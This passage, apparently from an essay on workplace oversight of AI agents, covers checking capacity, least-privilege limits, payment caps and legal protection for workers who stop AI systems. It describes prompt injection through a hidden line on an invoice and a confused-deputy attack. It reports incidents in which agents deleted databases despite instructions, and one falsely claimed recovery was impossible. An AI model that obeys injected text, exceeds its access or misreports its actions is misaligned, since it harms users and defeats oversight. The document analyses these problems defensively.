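An employer may therefore check a smaller share of its agents' work as they improve, provided that it has measured the improvement on its own claims. But it will be tempted to process more claims instead. If the error rate falls by 90%, to 0.2%, and the insurer gives the handler ten times as many claims, the agents still make 1.2 errors an hour. She still has time for only 20 checks an hour, which now cover one claim in 30, so she catches 0.03 errors an hour instead of 0.32. Long runs without errors may also dull her attention, as they seem to have done in Tempe.

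A low average also doesn't protect the insurer when conditions change. Suppose the new policy wording affects one claim in ten, the agents get all of those wrong, and the handler recognises 31% of such errors. If she checks 20 random claims an hour, she has a 47% chance of catching at least one error in the first hour. With five checks, her chance is 15%. An employer with an excellent model could reasonably drop most routine checks, but it should keep enough random ones to notice a new fault, and add more for a few days after it changes a policy or a vendor updates the model.

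### Does checking erase the productivity gain?

Aloisi and De Stefano warn that employers may expect more output because of AI even when workers spend considerable time checking and correcting its work. Whether AI makes workers more productive depends mostly on how long a check takes compared with doing the job by hand.

Suppose a claims handler without AI takes 12 minutes per claim and settles five an hour. If AI agents prepare the claims and she spends three minutes checking each one, she can settle 20 an hour, or 16 if the insurer leaves some slack. Even 16 is more than three times her old output. An insurer that had hoped for 60 an hour is comparing checked claims with claims nobody has read when it sees 20 as a loss of two thirds. If it has already promised its shareholders the full saving, that does not justify making the handler answer for the difference.

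For some tasks, fully checking an AI agent's work cancels the time saved. A programmer may need as long to understand a subtle change to a payment system as she would need to write it. The employer can keep such tasks for people, or let the agent do them and accept the errors. It should not count the time as saved and leave the programmer to do the checking in the evening.

Employers can also make checks shorter without making them worse. If the agent links each sum to the invoice line and policy clause it relied on, the handler can go straight to the evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking an answer easier than solving the problem alone, although in other work explanations increased it. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also helped, but it would use up much of the time the agents save,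 so the handler might do it only for the largest claims. A second AI system could pick out files for her to read. If such changes cut a check from three minutes to one without lowering her detection rate, she could read all 60 claims in an hour, with no slack. The insurer would need an audit to know whether she was still catching the errors.

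## Limiting and withdrawing an AI system's access

A claims handler who can read only a third of her agents' files needs some protection against what the agents do in the rest. Limiting their access provides this without taking any of her time. For example, if the payment system blocks agents from sending more than €500 at a time, no single payment in an unread file can lose more than that.

### Least privilege

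Such limits follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The best-known early statement of the rule is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which argued that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. They intended the rule to limit damage from accidents as well as attacks, since an error can damage only what the program can reach. The rule also helps investigators afterwards, because fewer programs could have caused the damage.

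Their glossary defines a "principal" as the entity to which a computer system grants access, "thus the unit of accountability". If the handler's four agents log in as her, the computer treats the five of them as one principal and records everything the agents do as her work.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the principle a formal control, AC-6, in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). As reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, AC-6 allows only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". It covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which include AI agents. US federal agencies must follow the catalogue, and private companies can choose to.

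An addition to the control, AC-6(8), stops software from running with more privileges than the person who runs it. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, a US government page for cloud suppliers, applies this to all software unless the supplier has explicitly documented an exception. Limiting software to the user's own access is sensible for a word processor, but it gives most agents too much. The handler may approve payments of up to €50,000 because a house fire sometimes costs that much and the insurer trusts her to notice when a sum looks absurd. An agent that settles claims for burst pipes needs a much lower limit.

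NIST has not finished any guidance specific to agents. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft concept for a NIST project. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would produce a practical implementation guide if it goes ahead. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, and in November NIST's Galluzzo (2026) was still presenting the next steps in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

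The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with help from cyber security agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives more detailed official advice. It calls strict least privilege "critical" and tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An insurer whose agents can each send €50,000 without approval is far from following this advice.

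### Why agents strain the rule

Ordinary software does the same few things every time, so an administrator can list the access it needs. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so the worker running it often can't say beforehand which systems it will have to open. The easiest solution is to let it use her login, which gives it every permission she has collected over the years, including some she has forgotten.

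Agents can also follow instructions in the documents they read. A language model receives both its orders and its documents as text, and it may treat part of a document as an order. If a fraudster adds a line in pale grey at the foot of a builder's invoice, telling any AI system to send the money to a different account, the agent may do so. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

An attacker who has no access to a payment system can use an AI agent's access instead. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this a "confused deputy". In their example, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions. The agencies recommend filters for malicious text but expect them to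 solve only part of the problem.

An AI system's speed makes excess access more dangerous. An employee who deletes the wrong folders by hand will probably notice, or a colleague will, before everything is gone. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a coding agent that allegedly erased about 466 files a second.

### An account for each agent

An employer should start by giving each agent its own account and key, and recording who oversees it. The insurer can then see that agent 3 made a payment, and close that agent's account without affecting the others. The agencies also recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent not on it.

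The next step is to limit each account to its task. An AI agent settling a claim for a ruined ceiling needs only that customer's policy and file. The insurer's systems can tie the agent's access to the claim number, so that access ends when the agent closes the file.

The insurer could also split the job in two. One agent would read the invoices and photographs, which might contain a hidden instruction, and enter a claim number and a sum in a form. It would have no power to pay. A separate program would make the payment, and only to the bank account already on the customer's record. The grey line at the foot of the invoice could no longer redirect the money, although it might still inflate the sum.

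Access should also be read-only by default, so an agent can look at records but change nothing until somebody gives it permission to make a particular change. Much of a claims agent's work is reading, because it has to check the cover, the excess and the invoice before it changes anything by paying the claim, writing a note or sending an email. The agencies suggest starting an agent with little access, widening it as the people who run it learn the agent's limits, and cutting it back after failures.

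### What a payment limit is worth

Suppose every payment the handler's four agents make is wrong and as large as the system allows. She notices after two hours, when they have made 120 payments. If the agents work under her own limit of €50,000 a payment, the insurer could lose €6 million. With a limit of €500 a payment, it could lose €60,000. Adding a cap of €10,000 a day for each agent would reduce the possible loss to €40,000.

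These are maximums, and most faults would cost far less. If the average payment is €1,500 and the new policy wording affects one claim in ten, two hours of errors would cost about €18,000. The limits are meant for worse faults, such as agents starting to ignore decimal points and reading €450.00 as €45,000. The handler's own limit would allow a payment of that size.

The daily cap can save the insurer more than the last €20,000. A limit on each payment protects the insurer only as long as the agents keep to 15 claims an hour. An agent stuck in a loop might send a payment every second, or 7,200 in two hours. At €500 each, those payments would total €3.6 million, but the cap would stop the agent after 20. Even at their normal pace, agents that always paid the maximum would reach the cap after 80 minutes, which would alert the handler 40 minutes sooner.

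Lower limits delay more claims, because every claim above the limit has to wait for a person. Suppose 30% of claims are for less than €500, 80% are for less than €2,000, and none exceeds €50,000. A €500 limit would then hold about 70% of claims for a person, a €2,000 limit about 20%, and a €50,000 limit none.

| Limit on each agent | Largest possible loss in two hours | Claims an hour that need a person |
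|---|---|---|
| €50,000 a payment | €6,000,000 | 0 |
| €2,000 a payment | €240,000 | 12 |
| €500 a payment | €60,000 | 42 |
| €500 a payment and €10,000 a day | €40,000 | 42 |

The handler can check about 16 claims an hour and still have some slack. A €500 limit would require 42 approvals an hour, enough work for three handlers, and she would have to rush through them all if the insurer did not hire two more. The €2,000 limit also leaves her time for a few random checks. An insurer could reasonably choose this limit and add a daily cap slightly above what each agent normally pays out.

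The payment system has to enforce whatever limit the insurer sets. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent may still send €5,000.

### Expiring keys, approvals and logs

An agent proves its identity to other systems with a credential, such as a password or a digital key. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done and, for the most consequential actions, ones that the system issues only at the moment of use. If a thief copies a key, or the handler's stop control fails, the expiry time limits how long the thief or the agent can keep using it. At one claim a minute, a key that lasts 15 minutes allows at most 15 more payments, compared with up to 480 for a key that lasts an eight-hour day.

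Letting an agent's permission expire helps only if the payment system checks that permission every time the agent uses it. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent keeps relying on permissions that the system approved at start-up, and an attacker uses them to reach customers' accounts.

Irreversible actions need a person's approval before they happen, and the riskiest need approval from a second person as well as the one running the agent. Deletion is the obvious example. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work after an agent got access to a production server. The agencies advise sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and they insist that people, not the agent, decide which ones need approval.

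A list of irreversible actions is harder to write than it looks. In August 2026, GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reported that an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user had removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. Few people would have expected that action to be irreversible.

A second person is useful because the handler may have misread the new policy wording in the same way as her agents, in which case she will approve what they propose. The agencies would let several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions and add a person when the stakes are high. But agents built on the same language model may all misread a policy in the same way, so the insurer should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

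The logs should show which agent acted, on whose instruction, with which permission and with whose approval. No agent should be able to change them. The agencies give a hypothetical example in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

The handler should be able to read the logs for her own agents, since she may need them to show that she did not make a payment. But a log of every instruction she gives also lets a manager watch her all day, so the employer should tell her what it will use the logs for.

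### Withdrawing the agent's access and keeping the worker's

The remaining measure is a control that lets the overseer withdraw the agents' access herself. Like a lockout, it should close their accounts and hold scheduled payments. It should also cancel any keys the agents hold and cut off any other agents they have started to do part of a task.

Her own access has to survive all this. If she withdraws the agents' access two hours into the day, she has 120 payments to review, customers to call and new claims to settle by hand. If the agents use her login, however, the only sure way to cut them off is to lock her out as well. She would then be slower to do it, and so would the IT department. Colleagues who saw her disabled account might assume that the insurer had suspended her. (An employer that cut off her AI tools to punish her for the stop would be retaliating, which is a different problem.)

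The employer may need to withdraw the worker's access, for instance because she has resigned or investigators suspect her of fraud. Because her agents have separate accounts, they could go on paying claims with nobody watching them. Closing her account should therefore pause her agents until a named colleague takes them over. The same arrangement would cover her holidays.

### Replit: eleven warnings in capital letters

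Replit sells a platform on which people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* recounts that the agent had instructions to freeze all changes, including eleven warnings in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent produced messages falsely claiming that recovery was impossible, but SaaStr got its data back.

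Replit had set the permissions. By default, its apps used one database for both testing and live data, so an agent working on a test had full control over the real records. "Our fault?" SaaStr asked, and said it had never imagined the two would be the same database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and promised a refund in a post quoted by NDTV. The Stack, a technology news site, attributed the deletion to the "vibe coding CEO" in its headline.

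Replit then separated the test and live databases. *Development and production*, Replit's current documentation, states that the agent cannot modify the live database and can view it only through a read-only copy. If the agent removes a column from the test database, publishing the app can still remove it from the live one, but Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user's approval.

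In workplace safety terms, the eleven warnings were an administrative control that worked only if the model followed them. The separation is an engineering control, so it works regardless of what text the model produces.

### Amazon: who misconfigured the role?

Amazon's cloud business had an outage in December 2025 after engineers let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes and the agent started to delete and recreate the whole environment it was working on. The Decoder reported that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which a change like this would normally require.

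Amazon traced the outage to "a misconfigured role", meaning a set of permissions attached to an account. It said the problem affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Employees had told the *Financial Times* that a second outage also affected Amazon's cloud business, which Amazon denied. One senior employee had told the newspaper the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

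In its statement, Amazon blamed "user error" but did not identify who had misconfigured the role. The company had also encouraged staff to use the tool. Engadget reported that its leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use and was tracking adoption closely. Amazon's remedy was compulsory peer review for access to live systems, which an individual engineer could not have imposed on the company. This looks like a moral crumple zone, though perhaps a mild one, since none of these accounts mentions anyone being disciplined.

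### PocketOS: a key in an unrelated file

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, had erased the database and its backups in nine seconds. The OECD's AI incident monitor records a 30-hour outage in its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

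A post on the website Bubbles sets out the steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential did not match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, for which it needed a key.
3. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. PocketOS used that key to add and remove web domains, but the key could also delete live data.
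5. Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation. It kept the backups in the same volume, so they disappeared as well.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* added that PocketOS had not realised what the key could do, and that the company eventually recovered the data. It also advised some caution, because part of the story came from the agent. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it produced what he called a written confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. A language model will write a plausible explanation whenever someone asks for one, so the confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, and the key's permissions are much better evidence.

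Railway decided what its keys could do, and PocketOS left one where the agent could read it. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the wider AI industry, and speaks of "systemic failures" in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to live systems. But if PocketOS did not know what the key could do, nobody there made that decision knowingly. A key that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious.

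Crane and Lemkin ran their own companies, so they could blame their vendors in public and nobody could discipline them for it. An employee would have been in a weaker position. In a large firm, the developer who happened to start the agent that afternoon would have to explain the loss to her manager, even if a colleague who left two years earlier had created the key.

### Why employers owe this to workers

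An insurer has its own reasons to limit its agents' access, but it also owes this to the handler, because her interests and the insurer's can differ. Suppose broad access saves the insurer €500,000 a year in staff time and carries a 5% chance each year of a €6 million loss. The expected loss is €300,000 a year, so the insurer comes out ahead on average and may sensibly take the risk. The handler gets none of the saving, and over five years she has a 23% chance of being the person whose agents lost €6 million.

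Under the argument from control, the insurer may take that risk only if it accepts any loss as its own. Security advice is less demanding. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to assign clear responsibility for errors that an agent causes, but an insurer could follow that advice by making the handler responsible for an account whose permissions she has never seen.

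A duty to the handler would require the insurer to show her what her agents can access and let her reduce that access without asking anyone. A manager should have to approve any increase, because extra access raises the risk to customers and the company. If the handler increases access herself against a rule she knows, she should be responsible for the consequences, but she should not be responsible for damage an agent does through access that the insurer gave it and that she could not see or change.

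The separate accounts also protect her, because if the agents act under her name, she may be unable to prove that she did not send a payment herself.

### Do tight limits drive people to unapproved tools?

Workers who find the approved agent too restricted may turn to an unapproved one. Some Replit customers were tempted to undo its new protection, which kept live and test databases separate. In a forum thread called *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepted the reasons for separate databases but found them "honestly a little annoying" while building something. Others suggested workarounds, such as pointing the live app at the test database.

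The worry that limits cause many workarounds is reasonable and old, though one thread is weak evidence for it. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their design principles because people apply protection correctly only when doing so is easy.

The workaround can be far more dangerous than the approved tool. If the handler lets an AI assistant in her web browser work while she is logged in, it can make payments up to her €50,000 limit, and the log will record them under her name. The payment system can reduce this risk by requiring a code from her phone before it sends a large sum.

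The better remedy is a quick way to get more access. If the handler needs an agent to read an old claims archive, someone should be able to grant that access within the hour, for that job only and with an expiry time. If such requests take three weeks, people will work around the limits, and the employer will be partly responsible. The employer should track how long it takes to answer these requests.

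### Do constant approval requests breed inattention?

An agent that asks permission for everything gives its overseer little real control. If each claim takes ten commands, the handler's four agents would send her 600 requests an hour, or one every six seconds. She would soon approve them without reading them, much as Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches.

A worker would also be tempted to turn off the requests for authorisation. Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and Amazon expects users to configure which actions it may take. A worker with a target to meet has a reason to allow many actions, and after a failure she will be on record as the person who allowed them. It is unclear whether this happened at Amazon.

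The objection is a good argument against requiring approval for everything, but not against limits such as a daily cap or a read-only account, which work without anyone's attention. An employer that sets these limits properly can reserve approval requests for the few actions that need judgement. With a €2,000 limit, the handler gets 12 requests an hour, and the insurer can count them in the capacity condition like any other check. Each request should show the recipient, the sum, the evidence for the payment and whether anyone can reverse it.

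The insurer should also review the requests. If the handler approves 500 requests of one kind in a row and an audit finds that all 500 approvals were right, the insurer could raise the limit for those payments so that she gets fewer requests.

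## Protecting workers who stop a system from retaliation

A claims handler may have a stop control, time to check her AI agents and sensible limits on them, yet leave them running because a false alarm could cost her a bonus. Stopping them for good reason mostly benefits the insurer and its customers, but she takes the blame if she turns out to be wrong. An employer that wants her to use the control has to promise not to punish her for using it and spell out what the promise covers.

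### What counts as retaliation

A protected act is one for which an employer may not punish a worker. Laws usually add a condition about what she believed at the time. The common ones, from the easiest to meet to the hardest, are:

- good faith, meaning that she honestly believed something was wrong
- reasonable belief, meaning that a sensible person who knew what she knew could have believed it too
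- serious danger, meaning that she also had reason to fear death or serious injury, usually very soon

Retaliation is any adverse treatment for a protected act. Dismissals and written warnings are easy to recognise, but a manager can also retaliate by giving the handler a lower rating, leaving her out of the bonus pool, moving her to the late shift or no longer offering her overtime.

An employer can also take away her AI tools. She settles five claims an hour by hand and 16 when agents prepare the files. If the insurer compares her output with her colleagues', she will soon rank at the bottom, and the insurer can dismiss her for poor performance three months later without mentioning that she stopped the system.

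Sometimes the insurer has a good reason to withdraw the handler's agents, for instance while someone looks for the fault. Its treatment of a colleague whose agents crashed on their own is a useful comparison. If the colleague got replacement agents the same afternoon and a lower target in the meantime, the handler should get both.

### Overriding, interrupting and refusing

Workers can resist an AI system in several ways, and they don't all deserve the same protection.

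| Act | Example | What it means for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding one output | The handler changes a payment from €900 to €600 | One claim has a different result |
| Interrupting the system | She stops all four agents | 60 claims wait for every hour of the stop |
| Refusing an assigned AI task | She declines to run eight agents instead of four | A manager must change the task or find someone else |
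| Refusing to use AI at all | She asks to settle every claim by hand | The employer must redesign her job |

Overriding the system is an overseer's job, so her employer has little excuse for punishing her for it. The employer can correct her if she gets overrides wrong, and train her if she keeps doing so, but if it lowered her rating for overriding "too often", she would learn to approve everything. Stopping the system is more disruptive, so it matters more what she must believe to be protected when she does it.

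A worker may refuse an assigned task without objecting to AI in general. For example, a claims handler might refuse to run eight agents that would together settle 120 claims an hour, when she could check at most 20. The argument from control supports her refusal if she would have to answer for the other 100, but her objection is much weaker if the insurer accepts those losses as its own.

A worker is in a better legal position when the task itself would be illegal. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* mentions seven US laws that protect employees who refuse a task they reasonably believe would violate those laws. US workers have no general right to refuse a task because it is unwise.

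### Refusing to use AI at all

Two American workers obtained exemptions from using AI in 2026. One was Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, who objected on environmental and ethical grounds that she connected to her religion. She requested the exemption in April, with advice from an employment lawyer and her local minister, and her employer agreed in mid-May, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026).

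In *The right to not use AI at work*, Nugent (2026) describes how David Durman, who helps researchers at the University of Kentucky apply for grants, got an exemption from using AI. Durman is a Humanist, and argued that his beliefs require him to take personal responsibility for the morality of his actions. He also objected to AI's effects on livelihoods, the environment and human creativity. He wrote to the university's equal opportunity office in late August, met its staff in mid-September and received the exemption on 25 September. The office found that the exemption placed no undue burden on his department, and he still does all his duties.

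Because both employers agreed, neither case sets a precedent. The relevant law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, requires employers to accommodate sincerely held religious beliefs, and some comparable ethical ones, unless this causes undue hardship. FordHarrison's *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use* explains that many courts used to accept anything above a minimal cost as undue hardship. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Groff v. DeJoy*, an employer has had to show substantial increased costs in relation to its particular business.

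Suppose an insurer has 50 handlers who each settle 16 AI-prepared claims an hour, 800 in total. If one of them works by hand, the total falls by 11, or 1.4%, which would be hard to call substantial. If ten do, it falls by nearly 14%. An insurer whose handlers only check AI agents' work might have no manual work to offer.

Lawyers disagree about how such requests would fare. Those interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) said companies should seriously consider the requests. David Walton, a partner at the law firm Fisher Phillips, predicts in the firm's notice *AI, Data, and Analytics Co-Chair Shares Thoughts on Religious Objections to AI* (2026) that the cases will probably fail in court. The outcome may depend largely on how much the worker asks for. Law360's *Handling Religious Objections to AI Use* advises employers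 to find out whether she objects to one tool or to all AI, including AI running in the background, and whether she also wants to restrict what her colleagues use.

This does little to help an overseer, because Title VII protects religious and moral objections, and a handler who thinks her agents misread policies has a practical one. The argument from control also doesn't give her a right to avoid AI altogether. An employer that provides the time, authority and limits she needs can fairly ask her to run agents, unless she has a separate claim of conscience.

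### The right to refuse dangerous work

The US law most often cited for refusals is section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act. It bars employers from discriminating against an employee for exercising a right under the act. The act doesn't mention a right to refuse work, so the Labor Department supplied a narrow one in a regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12. According to OSHA's summary, the regulation protects a refusal only if all of these conditions hold:

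- The employee reasonably feared death or serious injury.
- She refused in good faith.
- She had no reasonable, safe alternative assignment.
- There was no time for an official inspection, or one had already taken place.
- Where possible, she had asked the employer to correct the danger, and it had not done so.

The leading case began at a Whirlpool factory in Marion, Ohio, where conveyors carried appliance parts overhead. A wire screen about 20 feet above the floor caught anything that fell, and maintenance workers sometimes had to step on it to clear it. Several had fallen partly through. On 28 June 1974 one fell to his death. The company made some repairs and forbade anyone to step on the screen or its frame.

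Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, were not satisfied. They showed their foreman the dangerous spots and then asked the plant's safety director for the local OSHA office's phone number. He told them they "had better stop and think" but gave them the number. The next night their foreman ordered them to work on an old section of the screen, apparently against the company's own ban. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

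The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Whirlpool argued that Congress had rejected proposals for a "strike with pay" and for letting officials shut plants down. The Court answered that the regulation does not guarantee pay for refused work or let employees order a repair or clear other people from the area. An employee who refuses work risks dismissal if a court later finds that she acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

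Those limits helped the regulation survive, but they make it a poor model for protecting someone who oversees AI. Deemer and Cornwell could step away from the screen but had no power to stop the factory. If a claims handler steps away from her desk, her four AI agents keep paying claims. She has to stop the process itself, which is much closer to the shutdown power that Congress refused to give federal inspectors. She also fails the first condition, because a wrong payment on a ceiling claim doesn't put anyone's life at risk.

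### When the danger is to somebody else

A right to leave danger is of little use to an ambulance dispatcher or nurse who stops an AI system to protect other people. Convention 155, the ILO's safety treaty, has this weakness. Article 13 calls for protecting a worker from "undue consequences" if she leaves a situation that she reasonably believes is an imminent and serious danger to her life or health. Article 19(f) requires her to report the situation at once and bars the employer from making her return while the danger continues. Another article calls more generally for protecting workers from discipline for actions they properly take under national safety policy.

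European law has a broader rule. Article 8(4) of the European Union's Framework Directive, *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), protects workers who leave their workstation in the event of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger". Article 8(5) lets a worker who can't reach her superior stay and act against danger to herself or others, and her employer may not put her at a disadvantage for it unless she acted carelessly or negligently.

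Under Article 8(5), a nurse who bypasses an AI alarm filter to save a patient has some protection even if the bypass proves unnecessary, as long as she took reasonable care. But the article does not clearly cover her if her superior is in the next room. It is also unclear whether she is protected when the danger only appeared to exist, because Article 8 refers to the danger and not to the worker's belief in it.

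Britain settled that doubt in the worker's favour. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1992), the government promised to go beyond Article 8(4) by protecting every employee, regardless of length of service, who takes "appropriate action" in the face of serious and imminent danger. Section 44 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 now bars detrimental treatment short of dismissal for such action, and section 100 makes dismissal for the same reasons automatically unfair. A worker needs only a reasonable belief in serious and imminent danger. She may then leave, if she could not reasonably have averted the danger, or take appropriate steps to protect herself or others.

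A tribunal judges those steps by what the worker knew and by the facilities and advice available to her. The employer has a defence if she was so negligent that a reasonable employer might have treated her the same way. In 1999 an appeal tribunal considered the case of a chef who refused to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat. It held that the "other persons" a worker may protect include the public.

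American transport law also protects workers who refuse work that endangers other people. A truck driver may refuse to drive a vehicle that threatens the public, and a seaman may refuse duties for the same reason. The rail statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, comes closest to protecting someone who keeps a machine switched off. An employee responsible for inspecting or repairing track, structures or safety equipment may refuse to authorise their use, even if the danger is only to others. She must act in good faith and have no reasonable alternative, and a reasonable person must agree that there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury and no time to remove it another way.

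| Rule | Act it protects | Whose danger counts |
|---|---|---|
| US section 11(c) and its regulation | Refusing a task | The worker's |
| Convention 155, Article 13 | Leaving the danger | The worker's |
| Framework Directive, Article 8(5) | Acting to avert the danger | Anyone's |
| UK sections 44 and 100 | Leaving, or taking appropriate steps | Anyone's, if she acts; mainly her own, if she leaves |
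| US rail law | Refusing work, or refusing to authorise equipment | Anyone's |

All of these protections require a danger to life, limb or health. US offshore drilling rules go slightly further, requiring oil and gas operators to let anyone on site stop work, without fear of reprisal, when there is an imminent risk of death, serious harm or significant environmental damage. Regulators therefore already protect workers who stop work even when the only risk is to the environment, though extending that protection to large financial losses would still be a considerable step.

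### Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive

One European law protects overseers without requiring any danger at all. The Platform Work Directive, in full the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers companies such as ride-hailing apps that organise work through software. Article 10(2) deals with the people a platform appoints to oversee automated monitoring and decisions about its workers. It requires the platform to:

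- provide enough staff for effective oversight
- ensure that overseers have the competence, training and authority the function requires, including authority to override automated decisions
- protect them from dismissal "or its equivalent", disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions

Suppose a delivery platform's software suspends a rider for fraud because two of his orders went missing, and an overseer reinstates him after reading his messages to the customers. She qualifies for protection because she was doing her job, and she need not show that anyone was in danger or that the rider would have suffered serious harm. If her manager then cuts her rating because she reinstates too many riders, the cut looks like adverse treatment.

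A worker who reviews a platform's automated suspensions would probably have many to reverse. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing (Simet and Bacciarelli 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A platform that treats a high override rate as poor performance may therefore be punishing accurate work.

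The article mentions overriding decisions but not interrupting the system. Under Article 10(3), the platform must change or discontinue a system if oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights. An overseer who recommends switching the system off is presumably exercising her function, but the directive doesn't clearly let her switch it off herself. It also has no exception for carelessness like the one in Article 8(5) of the Framework Directive, so courts may have to decide whether an overseer who recklessly overrides a decision is still exercising her function.

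Proving retaliation is another difficulty. Under Article 23, a rider who shows facts suggesting that the platform dismissed him for using his rights can make the platform prove that it had another reason. He can also demand the reasons in writing. But the article gives these advantages only to "persons performing platform work", which doesn't include an overseer at head office. She would have to rely on her country's ordinary rules of evidence, unless national lawmakers add protections for her.

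Under Article 24, fines for breaches of Articles 7 to 11 can reach the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But data protection authorities enforce those articles only on data protection matters, and it is unclear whether demoting an overseer is one. Other breaches fall under national penalties, which must be effective, dissuasive and proportionate.

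Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and four of the 27 met the deadline. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report based on EUobserver's count, lists Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia.

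In most of the EU, an overseer generally can't enforce this protection against a private employer until her country transposes the directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also fear some governments will weaken existing labour laws when they transpose it. The European Commission urged states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026), and it can take them to court if they don't. Germany had to pay €34 million for transposing the EU's whistleblower directive late.

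Even full transposition would not help the claims handler, because her agents make decisions about customers and her insurer is not a platform. Lawmakers could copy Article 10(2) almost word for word for other overseers, extending it to cover interrupting a system as well as overriding it, and giving overseers the same advantage on proof that riders have.

### A false alarm that delays 120 claims

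At ten one morning, the handler sees her agents paying for fences that blew down in a storm. She remembers an email announcing that the insurer no longer covers fences. She stops all four agents and asks the underwriting department, which answers at noon that the exclusion applies only to policies renewed since October. The agents were right to pay, but 120 claims have waited in the meantime, and her manager wants to give her a written warning.

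| Standard | What decides the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | Whether she honestly suspected a fault | The warning is retaliation |
| Reasonable belief | Whether a sensible handler could have suspected it from the same information | It depends on the email |
| Serious danger | Whether she had reason to fear death or serious injury | She has no protection |

Her good faith is easy to establish here because she asked underwriting at once and nothing suggests another motive. It would be harder to establish if she had told a colleague that she wanted a quiet morning.

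Under the reasonable-belief standard, she should win if the email left out the date. If it gave the date in its first line, the manager has a better argument, though a tribunal might still find that someone watching four agents could reasonably stop them before looking up an old email. The manager also knows the answer now, and people tend to think an answer was obvious once they know it.

Under the serious-danger standard, she would lose even if she had been right and saved the insurer a lot of money. Most refusal rights in current law use some version of this test, so they give almost no protection to people who run AI in offices.

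Good faith seems the best standard for protecting workers who stop their own agents when a delay does little harm. Suppose a fault would cost the insurer €18,000 in two hours, about as much as the misread policy wording did. If only one suspicion in ten is correct, each stop saves €1,800 on average, or €15 for each claim it delays. The insurer should therefore want the handler to stop the agents when she suspects a fault, even though she will usually be wrong.

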